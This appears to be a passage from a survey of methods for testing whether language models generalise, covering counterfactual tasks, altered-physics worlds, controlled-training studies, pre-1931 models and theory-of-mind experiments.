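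Trouble with counting also explains some failures better than others. A problem with a step of one needs only the next letter, which the models could usually supply in the comprehension checks. Lewis and Mitchell also tested number puzzles in a three-by-three grid and moved the empty cell away from its usual place in the bottom right corner. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people did no worse. Those puzzles don't involve positions in a shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was in all nine checks. However, Lewis and Mitchell did not let the models reason step by step, while people could take as long as they liked, so the results are good evidence that the models' immediate answers were fragile but weaker evidence about what the models could work out step by step.

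Newer models do much better on the shuffled-alphabet test. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) repeated it on five of them in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, with 600 problems for each step size.

| Model | Step of one (%) | Step of two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
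| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People scored 51.5% on the two-step problems in the earlier study. GPT-5.4's near-perfect score shows that the failures of 2023 were not due to an inherent limit of language models. However, the shuffled alphabet and its problems have been public since 2023, so the newer models may have been trained on them. Long and colleagues also left out the ordinary alphabet, so their results can't show whether GLM-5.3 struggles specifically with altered alphabets or with letter puzzles in general.

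Scoring probably lowers some of these figures too, because an answer can be marked wrong even though it follows a rule that fits the example. Suppose the example turns *xklyw* into *xylkw*. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed an alternative rule, including 16 of its 20 errors on problems about repairing a sequence. Most of the newer models were also weak on these problems. Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of the two-step versions right, but Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer.

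### Invented rules and reasoning models

Other tests invent a rule instead of altering an old one. *KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this for operations, logic, ciphers and puzzles, and adds a fifth category of counterfactual problems. Each question comes with a description of the rule, so the model needs little outside knowledge. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 72.9% right, compared with 58.0% for GPT-4o. This suggests that training a model to reason at length helps it apply unfamiliar rules. The benchmark can't show how much the unfamiliarity itself lowers accuracy, because an invented rule has no usual version to compare it with.

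*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) changes the details of a football shootout while keeping the work the same. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads the commentary and names the winner. In one version, teams score by missing the net. In another, they win ice creams instead of points. In a third, they shoot the net at the ball. No version requires the model to count past five. The two reasoning models in the study got everything right with no worked examples in the prompt. The others averaged around 90% and were more sensitive to changes in the rules, such as scoring for misses.

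Models trained to reason can still fail when a familiar problem is changed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), researchers gave two small reasoning-trained models problems whose premises contradicted what the models had memorised. The larger model scored 41.2% on these problems and 74.8% on ordinary ones, while the smaller scored 36.0% and 64.2%. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues altered competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles so that the standard solution no longer worked. Reasoning models often ignored the changed condition and solved the familiar problem. In some cases they treated the change as an error in the question, which can be reasonable, since a person who sees one odd word in a famous puzzle may also assume it is a misprint.

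### Worlds with different physics

In all these tests, the question includes the new rule or an example of it. Some tests from 2026 instead change a law of physics and require the model to discover the new law using observations or a simulated laboratory.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, built matched pairs of worlds. One follows a real law, and the other follows an altered version with the same inputs and the same possible experiments. In the easier task, the model receives a formula that combines both laws:

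G(x; s) = (1 − s) g(x) + s g′(x)

Here g is the real law, g′ is the altered one, and the model has to work out from observations whether the hidden switch s is 0 or 1. In the harder task, it has to find the law without any candidates. These are GPT-6 Astra's success rates on classic laws with four observations, where success requires both accurate predictions and the exact formula:

| Task | Real law | Altered law |
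|---|---|---|
| Choose between two candidates | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| Find the law unaided | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra could clearly accept evidence for an unfamiliar law, since it did no worse when the law it had to choose was an altered one. However, none of the nine models found an altered law unaided from four observations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting altered ones, but a model could also score zero because its prior knowledge no longer helps. For a real law, that knowledge already indicates what kind of formula to expect, and the data only need to confirm it. Even with no observations, GPT-6 Astra's predictions for the real laws scored 0.64 out of 1. For an altered law, a model has to work out the whole formula from four data points, which many different formulas may fit.

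Results with more data support this explanation. On altered laws taken from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra predicted new cases within the permitted error in 65.3% of runs after eight observations. Finding the exact formula remained difficult, and strong models tended to fit the data with polynomials, which can predict well without being the underlying law.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes observations in everyday language and asks models to infer the rules, state them precisely and make predictions. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a constant force produces a constant speed and an object travels twice as far in twice the time. Under Newton's laws, an object starting from rest would travel four times as far. A model that answers "four times" makes the same kind of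 mistake as one that answers 62 in base 9.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. In the complicated world, they almost always predicted whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often calculated the wrong ratio because they reverted to ordinary physics. They also tended to miss these errors when they reviewed their work. The pass rates are rough because there were so few runs, but the errors are fairly direct evidence that familiarity with ordinary physics interfered with applying the new rules.

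In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) let models run experiments with moving particles in 22 worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when it had five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, while GPT-5.4 passed about 1% on a single attempt. The hardest worlds contained hidden particles or extra dimensions, which would be difficult to discover whatever laws a model already knew. The study has no matching worlds that follow ordinary physics, so its results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the strange laws.

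These models had been told there was a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave models no such hint and let them choose what to investigate in worlds with altered physical laws, where, for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly. The models left some anomalies uninvestigated and only partly identified the altered laws.

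### Missing rule or competing habit

A model may know how to add in any base but fail in base 9 because base 10 is such a strong habit. Similarly, people slow down and make mistakes when they name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, even though they can name colours. A performance gap on a counterfactual task may therefore reflect interference from the old rule rather than the lack of a general one.

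A test with invented digits could separate the two explanations. The prompt would list ten new symbols in order for base 10 and nine for base 9, and explain when to carry. A sum written in these symbols has no familiar answer to fall back on. Each model would then do four versions of the task: base 10 and base 9, with ordinary and invented digits. If A is accuracy, the effect of the habit is roughly

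(A₁₀ − A₉ with ordinary digits) − (A₁₀ − A₉ with invented digits).

If a model can add in any base but has a strong base-10 habit, it should do badly only in base 9 with ordinary digits. If it has no general method, it should do badly with invented digits in both bases. The test is imperfect because a model could translate the ten invented symbols back into ordinary digits and then use its habit. Looking up unfamiliar symbols also adds work, although about the same amount in both bases.

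The symbol alphabets that Lewis and Mitchell used come close to this design. Punctuation marks have no habitual order to suppress, so interference can't explain why the GPT models did even worse with symbols than with shuffled letters. The comparison is loose, though, because there were only 40 of the simplest symbol problems, and they covered only two of the six types of change.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in other number bases. When it had to answer without working step by step, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Both bases conflict with the habit of adding in base 10, so that habit alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. GPT-4 had probably seen far more base 8 in training, because programmers use it much more than base 9.

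The football results suggest interference instead. Counting misses is no harder than counting hits, and a model that can do one presumably has the ability to do the other. Some of GPT-4's trouble with base 9 may also have been a failure to use an ability it had. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. The examples may have helped it follow the new rule or shown it a good way to lay out the steps. Either way, its first score greatly understated how well it could add in base 9.

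## Controlling what the model was trained on

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9 because of its training text, and the same uncertainty affects every test that changes only the question. If researchers choose the training data themselves and know it contains no example of a task, a model that performs the task must have generalised from something else. The researchers can then look up what that was.

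Controlling the training data is the strongest control available, but each method has limitations. Researchers can train a small model from scratch on artificial data, so that they know everything it has seen, but the model is far simpler than the ones people use. They can train an existing model further on invented material, but this controls only what it knows about that material. Or they can withhold a whole kind of text, such as everything published after 1930, if they can filter it out reliably.

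### Two operations on a string of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on problems that apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so HUSP becomes UHFC. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so HUSP becomes USPH. A typical problem gives a four-letter string and two operations to apply in order. The model writes the intermediate string and then the answer. This is a miniature version of a chain of thought, the working that a language model writes out before it answers.

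The researchers then left some combinations of operations out of the training data and tested the models on them.

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as tested | Same as trained | 100% | 100% |
| F1F1, F1F2, F2F1 | F2F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1F2, F2F1, F2F2 | F1F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1F2 | F2F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2F1 | F1F2 | 0% | 100% |

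When F2F2 or F1F1 was missing from training, the models got the first operation right and the second wrong. One model, trained only on F1 followed by F2, had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It wrote UHFC and then HFCU, which is the result of F1 followed by F2. The perfect scores in the last two rows have the same cause. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model can follow the order it was trained on and still be right. When Zhao and colleagues introduced an operation for which order matters, these scores also fell to 0%.

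Changes in string length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong and tended to produce four letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

They support this with a theorem about the average loss, a measure of how wrong a model's outputs are:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

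R_test and R_train are the average losses on test and training problems, B is the largest possible loss on one problem, and n is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the two sets of problems differ, from 0 if they come from the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. In the experiments with missing combinations or new lengths, Δ is 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2B. Since the average loss can't exceed B, the theorem allows any test result, and the case for the mirage depends on the experiments.

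The experiments also have a weakness, because the training data fit more than one rule. In the second row of the table, every training problem that began with F2 continued with F1. "Do what the second label says" fits these data, but so does "after F2, do F1". With only two operations, a model has little evidence that the labels are independent.

Another of the study's results supports this reading. The models quickly learned a missing combination when it made up about 0.015% of some additional training data. So few examples can have covered only a small fraction of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so the models could probably already carry out both operations and needed to learn mainly that the combination was possible. Zhao and colleagues instead describe such training as a patch that widens what the model has seen without giving it a general ability.

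In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters (weights) is too small to represent reasoning models. Goedecke also argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, not reasoning, because the solver never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. The second objection goes too far if it means that following a rule is irrelevant to reasoning. But the letter problems do leave out the search for a method, which is much of the work in mathematics or programming.

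### Seven million small programs

The letter experiments sort test problems into familiar and unfamiliar. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) instead measured how far each problem was from the training data. Their programs are formulas in one variable, x, built from the four arithmetic operations and sin, cos, exp, log and square root, with at most six operations in each. They enumerated every such formula and kept the roughly 7 million that had enough valid outputs. A model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that reproduces all of them.

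Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between formulas in two ways. Formulas are close in behaviour if their graphs have similar shapes, and close in structure if they are written in similar ways. For example, x + x and x × x have nearly the same structure, but one graph is a straight line and the other is a parabola. For each measure, they trained models on formulas from the 80% nearest the centre of the collection, then tested the models on new formulas from the same region and from the 20% outside it.

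Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference, and models solved 13.1% of the problems on the first attempt in both regions. With unfamiliar structures, success fell from 18.8% to 13.0%. Voigt and colleagues describe this as a drop of over 30%, which is correct in relative terms, but it is much smaller than the drop in the letter experiments, where success fell to zero. Formulas with unusual structures may also be harder to find regardless of the training data. Training another model on the outer region and testing it there would separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

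The researchers also found that, outside the training distribution, the problems a model solved were on average closer to its training examples than the ones it failed. They interpret this as a kind of fuzzy retrieval, in which the model interpolates between known examples. The result fits that explanation, but it would also occur if the model had learned a rule that works only for some kinds of formula.

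Their clearest result comes from comparing training sets. They trained models on a million formulas chosen for variety in behaviour, in structure, or in both, and tested each model on formulas chosen in each of these three ways. The table shows first-attempt success rates.

| Variety in training | Tested on variety in both | In behaviour | In structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
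| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The behaviour-trained model was the best of the three by a wide margin on formulas selected in the same way, but the worst on the other two tests, so researchers who had used only the first kind of formula would have misjudged it.

### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues answer part of Goedecke's objection about size in the current version of the letter study. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and the larger ones failed in the same way. In the formula study, larger models did better on everything, but each further gain of the same size took several times more computing power, and the gap for unfamiliar structures widened. However, those models had only two to eight layers and wrote no intermediate reasoning.

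These models differ from commercial ones in training data as well as size. Training on two letter operations does not require even a 3-billion-parameter model to learn that instructions can be combined freely, while a model trained on the web has processed millions of texts that combine them. The formula results suggest that training data matters a good deal, since better-chosen data nearly doubled the success rate on the mixed test without a larger model or more examples.

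Zhao and colleagues also trained two existing models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. Both got 100% right on the combinations in the new data. On combinations of familiar operations that were missing from that data, Llama got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither got any one-step problems right, and the better one got 0.3% of three-step problems right.

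The failure on one-step problems is odd because every two-step solution begins by applying one operation. Overtraining probably explains it. The models trained for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples, about 3 million in all, and learned to produce two steps whatever the question. This is a useful warning about training a large model on a narrow task, but it is much weaker evidence about how Llama or Qwen would do if a prompt explained the two operations instead.

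A small model trained on controlled data is most useful for testing what a certain kind of data is enough to teach. It can show that training on a million formulas of one kind doesn't teach a model to write formulas in general. Finding out whether a much larger and more varied collection would do so requires a separate experiment.

### Adding invented facts and words

Training an existing model further on invented material keeps its size and general knowledge. Suppose researchers write a thousand documents about a made-up metal, torvium, which melts at 40 °C, and continue the model's training on them. They then ask the model, without showing it the documents, whether a torvium spoon is suitable for stirring hot tea. None of the documents mentions spoons or tea, so the model has to combine the melting point with what it already knows about tea. The researchers also ask a copy of the model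 that wasn't trained on the documents, to measure how often it would guess correctly without them.

In SynthWorlds the invented facts were in the prompt, so a model could look them up. Here the facts are only in the model's weights, and a correct answer shows that it can draw inferences from something it learned in training. The researchers know everything the model has seen about torvium, but not what it has seen about spoons. They also have to make sure that the training documents don't reveal the conclusion, for example with a remark that torvium is useless for cutlery.

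A test can also rely on words that are unfamiliar to the model, but only if the model hasn't seen them elsewhere in training. COGS, a 2020 test, asks a model to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its training set includes "hedgehog" in only one sentence, as the subject, and the test uses the word as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". A model that passes has apparently learned that a noun can fill either role. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretrained models did clearly better on COGS than models trained from scratch.

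Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky pointed out in 2022 that web text used for pretraining almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as a grammatical object many times, so that use of the word is not new to the model. They replaced the controlled words with strings such as *bahufowu*, after searching T5's pretraining text to confirm that the strings were absent. T5's overall accuracy fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. In another version, they added new entries to the model's vocabulary, which start without any learned meaning, and accuracy was at most 32%.

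They concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated generalisation. Their own check complicates that conclusion. It used the new words in other sentences but in the same role as in training, so the model only had to generalise the word itself.

| Controlled words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New vocabulary entries | 79% | 37% |

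T5 did no worse with invented strings in the new role than in the familiar one. The strings themselves were hard for it, perhaps because it has to copy them piece by piece. It did much worse in the new role only with the new vocabulary entries.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and found that invented words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not those of models without pretraining, for which "hedgehog" and *bahufowu* are equally new. Prior exposure to the words can't explain the whole benefit of pretraining, however, because Orhan found that pretraining only on other languages, or only on program code, also helped with these English tests. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly hurt performance.

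Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining for a smaller T5 with new vocabulary entries. Accuracy was 75% with no pretraining, 52% with 50 million tokens, 79% with 100 million, and 28% for the standard model, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens. The standard model's text came from a different source, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. Even so, nobody could have predicted the 28% from the other results, which is a good reason to be cautious about the letter and formula results too.

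### Models that stop at a particular year

Researchers can withhold a subject from a fairly large model by training it on text that predates the subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. There were no digital computers in 1930, so they tested whether such models could learn to program. They gave the models a few Python functions in the prompt and 100 attempts at each exercise in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems.

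The models solved some of the exercises, and the larger ones did slightly better, but they solved far fewer than models with the same design trained on the modern web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

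Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, and texts from before 1931 do discuss ciphers and subtraction. But a model that copies the example and makes small random changes could also produce the minus sign in 100 attempts. It would help to know how many attempts made that change and how many made a pointless one.

The modern twin of talkie has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computation, but it did better on standard tests. When the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap roughly halved. They attribute the rest to the subjects the old texts cover and to scanning errors. They found that training on machine-scanned text was 30% as efficient as training on text transcribed by people, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. A poor score from talkie can therefore reflect bad scans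 as well as missing knowledge. Modern scanning software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

Filtering by date also lets some later text through, since a library may misdate a book or a reprint may have a new introduction. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would invalidate a test of whether it can predict the Second World War. They matter less for a test of Python, because a footnote about Roosevelt doesn't teach programming. Outsiders could not check for other leaks when the model came out, and Willison (2026) hoped the developers would later release the training data.

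Other projects have also had difficulty keeping later text out of their training data. The developer of GPT-1900, a model meant for physics as it stood in 1900, found that the standard version's data included some later text and built another version without it, according to the model's description, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks the cutoff of TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The results suggest that the cutoff generally holds. Such a check is good at detecting widespread leakage but could easily miss a few stray documents on one subject.

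Training a historical model to hold a conversation can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and generate practice conversations, and the smaller talkie began to produce modern-style lists. TypewriterLM's developers instead took the example answers from historical documents. The version of a model from before any conversational training is safer for testing what it can work out for itself.

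Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, built a 340-million-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff for about $80. Larger models cost more, and the supply of old text limits how capable they can be, which more money can't easily fix. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Some tests, such as whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, may need a much stronger model than the surviving text can support.

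A much easier substitute is to prompt an ordinary model to use only knowledge from before a given year and to assume it never learned anything later, as *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) does. But the later knowledge is still in the model's weights. If the model "predicts" an invention, nobody can tell whether it reasoned its way to the invention or recalled it from training.

### Withholding talk of consciousness

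The same problem arises when a language model describes feelings. People often write about what they feel, so a model can produce such sentences by pattern matching whether or not it has experiences. Researchers who study preferences in existing models partly avoid this problem by looking at what the models choose. A more radical proposal is to build a system never exposed to talk of consciousness and see whether it arrives at the idea by itself.

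The reasoning behind this comes from the philosopher Todd Moody's thought experiment about zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly like people but experience nothing. Moody argued that a civilisation of zombies would never come up with the concept of conscious experience, because they would have nothing for it to refer to. If he is right, a system's inventing the concept without help would be evidence that it has experiences.

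It would be very hard to run this test on a language model. Removing philosophy books would not be enough, because novels, letters and medical notes are full of people who see, hurt and remember. Filtering by date is much easier, yet the filters for talkie still let through text about a world war that happened after its cutoff.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, used no human text. They trained pairs of simple agents by rewarding success at a shared task. Each agent could observe only its own state but needed to know its partner's, and it could send one of seven meaningless tokens at a time. The agents had no built-in word for "I" and no component that represented themselves.

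The agents learned to send messages about their own states and to track those states over time, though the task makes both almost unavoidable. Wu and Xiao's main finding is that when a channel echoed an agent's message back to it, sometimes wrongly, the agent learned to detect when the echo differed from what it had meant to send, and to respond. To check that the agents were not just reacting to an extra input, the researchers ran versions in which the echo came from a different episode, or in which both agents' messages arrived in random order without labels.

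Since the agents had no human text to imitate, they must have learned this from the task, which is an advantage over asking a language model about itself. But ordinary error-checking in a computer network also compares a sent message with its echo, and few people would take that as a sign of experience. Wu and Xiao don't claim that their agents have experiences, and say they are studying structures that consciousness might require. With seven tokens and episodes of ten steps, the agents could hardly have expressed the concept Moody had in mind. Their not expressing it isn't evidence against experience either, since a newborn baby has no concept of consciousness and may still feel pain.

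## Tracing an answer to one feature of the input

A researcher can test whether a model uses a particular feature of a question by changing only that feature and seeing whether the answers change. Most researchers can't choose a large model's training data, but they can run this test because it only requires changing the prompt.

The researcher first names the feature exactly, for example "the character sees the object move", and then writes matched conditions that differ only in that feature. Other details that could affect the answer, such as the characters' names or the order of two places in the story, should vary at random or appear equally often in every condition. Any consistent difference in the model's answers between conditions then comes from the feature, or from something the researcher accidentally changed along with it.

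Researchers have often used this method on stories about false beliefs. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Sally will look in the basket when she returns, because she didn't see the move. Psychologists use such stories to test for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. But Sally's story is so common in print that a language model may simply have learned to answer "basket".

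### Crossing structure with wording

A researcher who suspects this could write the story with two structures and two wordings. In one structure the character misses the move, and in the other she stays and watches it. The wording is either the classic one or a new one about a mechanic, a wrench, a van and a shed. Here are made-up accuracy figures for the four combinations:

| | Classic wording | New wording | Average |
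|---|---|---|---|
| Character misses the move | 96% | 60% | 78% |
| Character sees the move | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 68% | 70% | |

A main effect is the difference that one feature makes on average. For structure it is 78 − 60 = 18 points, and for wording it is 68 − 70 = −2 points. The interaction measures how much the effect of one feature depends on the other:

(96 − 60) − (40 − 80) = 76 points.

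The classic wording raises accuracy by 36 points when the character misses the move and lowers it by 40 points when she sees it, so the main effect of wording is small. A model that tends to answer "basket" whenever it recognises Sally's story would produce this pattern. A researcher who tested only the classic false-belief story would have reported 96% accuracy and missed the problem.

### Early success and small alterations

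In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to several models and concluded that the best did about as well as nine-year-old children. In one story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 98% probability as the place where John thinks the cat is. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the story that should change the answer.

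| Change to the story | Right answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the original container |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original container | 98% |
| Both containers are transparent | New container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | New container | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | New container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New container | 99% |

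Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A program that gets easy products like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply. The failures could have several causes, though, and Ullman mentions poor understanding of scenes and of words like "on". The stories about John also kept the line that he "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which might suggest that he hasn't noticed the cat.

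*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 later solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. It still failed when containers were transparent. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which it went wrong. In one of their stories, a transparent container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container, and the model has to say which of the two foods she loves. The answer is ice cream, because she can see it. The researchers tried different additions to 14 such stories and sampled 20 answers to each version.

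| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually preferred the label even when the story said that anyone could see inside. Accuracy reached 90% only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. A nearly identical sentence about the label gave 27%, so the extra length can't explain the improvement. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but misses the common-sense inference that people recognise what they look at. The experiment locates the failure well, but working out what people know from what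 they can see is arguably part of theory of mind, and the successful version of the story supplied that inference.

### Newer models and true beliefs

In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated stories by varying who enters, leaves, speaks or moves an object, and searched for ones that models find hard. GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B none, according to Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. Because of that search, the scores reflect worst-case performance rather than performance on typical stories.

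Newer models may have seen Ullman's stories in training, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new ones, based on seven of his alterations, for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Claude got full marks on ten of them when it could reason at length, and seven points out of ten when it couldn't. The other four stories had transparent containers or objects lying on containers. Every model got zero on these except GPT-5, which got half marks on two of them.

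In one of the four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such stories require a mental picture of the scene. Claude's remark looks more like pattern matching to a familiar plot, but two stories per alteration are too few to be sure.

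Ullman's alterations mostly turn a false belief into a true one. An ordinary true-belief story does the same more simply, by having the character stay and watch the move. Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from an earlier study show why a test needs both kinds of story:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
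| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

A test with only false-belief stories would give o1-preview a perfect score. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it gained 37 points on false-belief stories and lost 37 on true-belief stories. It became more likely to attribute false beliefs to characters, but no better at identifying when they had them. More reasoning effort did not produce this trade-off in the full version of o1, whose true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% while its false-belief score barely changed.

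An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the names, colours and objects in a story independently of what it revealed about an object's true location. In every condition, GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character should expect the object, while GPT-4o was inconsistent. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan actions that would give someone a particular belief, which a model that had only learned to answer "basket" could not do. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the false-belief tasks, compared with about 55% for people.

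### Effects of wording and format

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used a factorial design, which tests every combination of the features being varied. Four features had two values each: whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence said what the character "thinks" or where he "looks", which place the story mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. This made 16 versions of each of 12 stories. The researchers gave all 192 passages to 41 open models and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places as the next word.

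Fourteen of the models were sensitive to what the character knew. The best got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people. Both people and models named the original place more often after "thinks" than after "looks", perhaps because writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are wrong. A study that used only "thinks" and only false-belief stories would therefore overstate accuracy. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), this effect of wording remained after post-training, even though other results improved. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models and did not let the others reason before answering, so their results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

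The answer format can also be a confound. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. On HiToM, which asks about up to four levels of nested belief, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B improved markedly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. Gong and colleagues conclude that these models match options instead of deducing the answer.

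But the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens where they could. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at that length, so the limit may have cut off its reasoning before it answered. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.481 to 0.706 when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which also fits this explanation. Removing the options may have helped partly by shortening the reasoning.

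### The same comparison inside a model

Sahin and colleagues used matched prompts to find out which parts of a model respond to which feature of the prompt. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B and studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some pairs of prompts differed in whether a character's belief was out of date, some in the right answer, and some in both. They took a head's output on one prompt, inserted it while the model processed the other, and measured how far the answer shifted.

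Heads in the middle layers responded mostly to whether the belief was out of date, and heads in later layers mostly to which answer was right. Across all 1,920 heads, the sum of the effects of the two separate changes closely predicted the effect of making both (a correlation of 0.98). In terms of the two-by-two example, the two features showed little sign of interacting.

They then replaced the belief with a photograph taken before the object moved, and in another task with a copied list in Python. There, `b = a.copy()` keeps the old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` does not. Mostly the same heads responded in all three tasks. Signals from photograph prompts changed answers about beliefs as strongly as signals from belief prompts did, but signals from code had much less effect on answers about photographs.

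A memorised plot about Sally can't explain this overlap, because the code has no plot. The overlap suggests that the model relies on a general method for detecting that a record no longer matches the world, not only one specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has additional mechanisms for beliefs.

### Labels made from hidden states

Matched conditions can also help test claims that a model can observe itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments that seemed to show models reporting on their own hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of the text it is processing.

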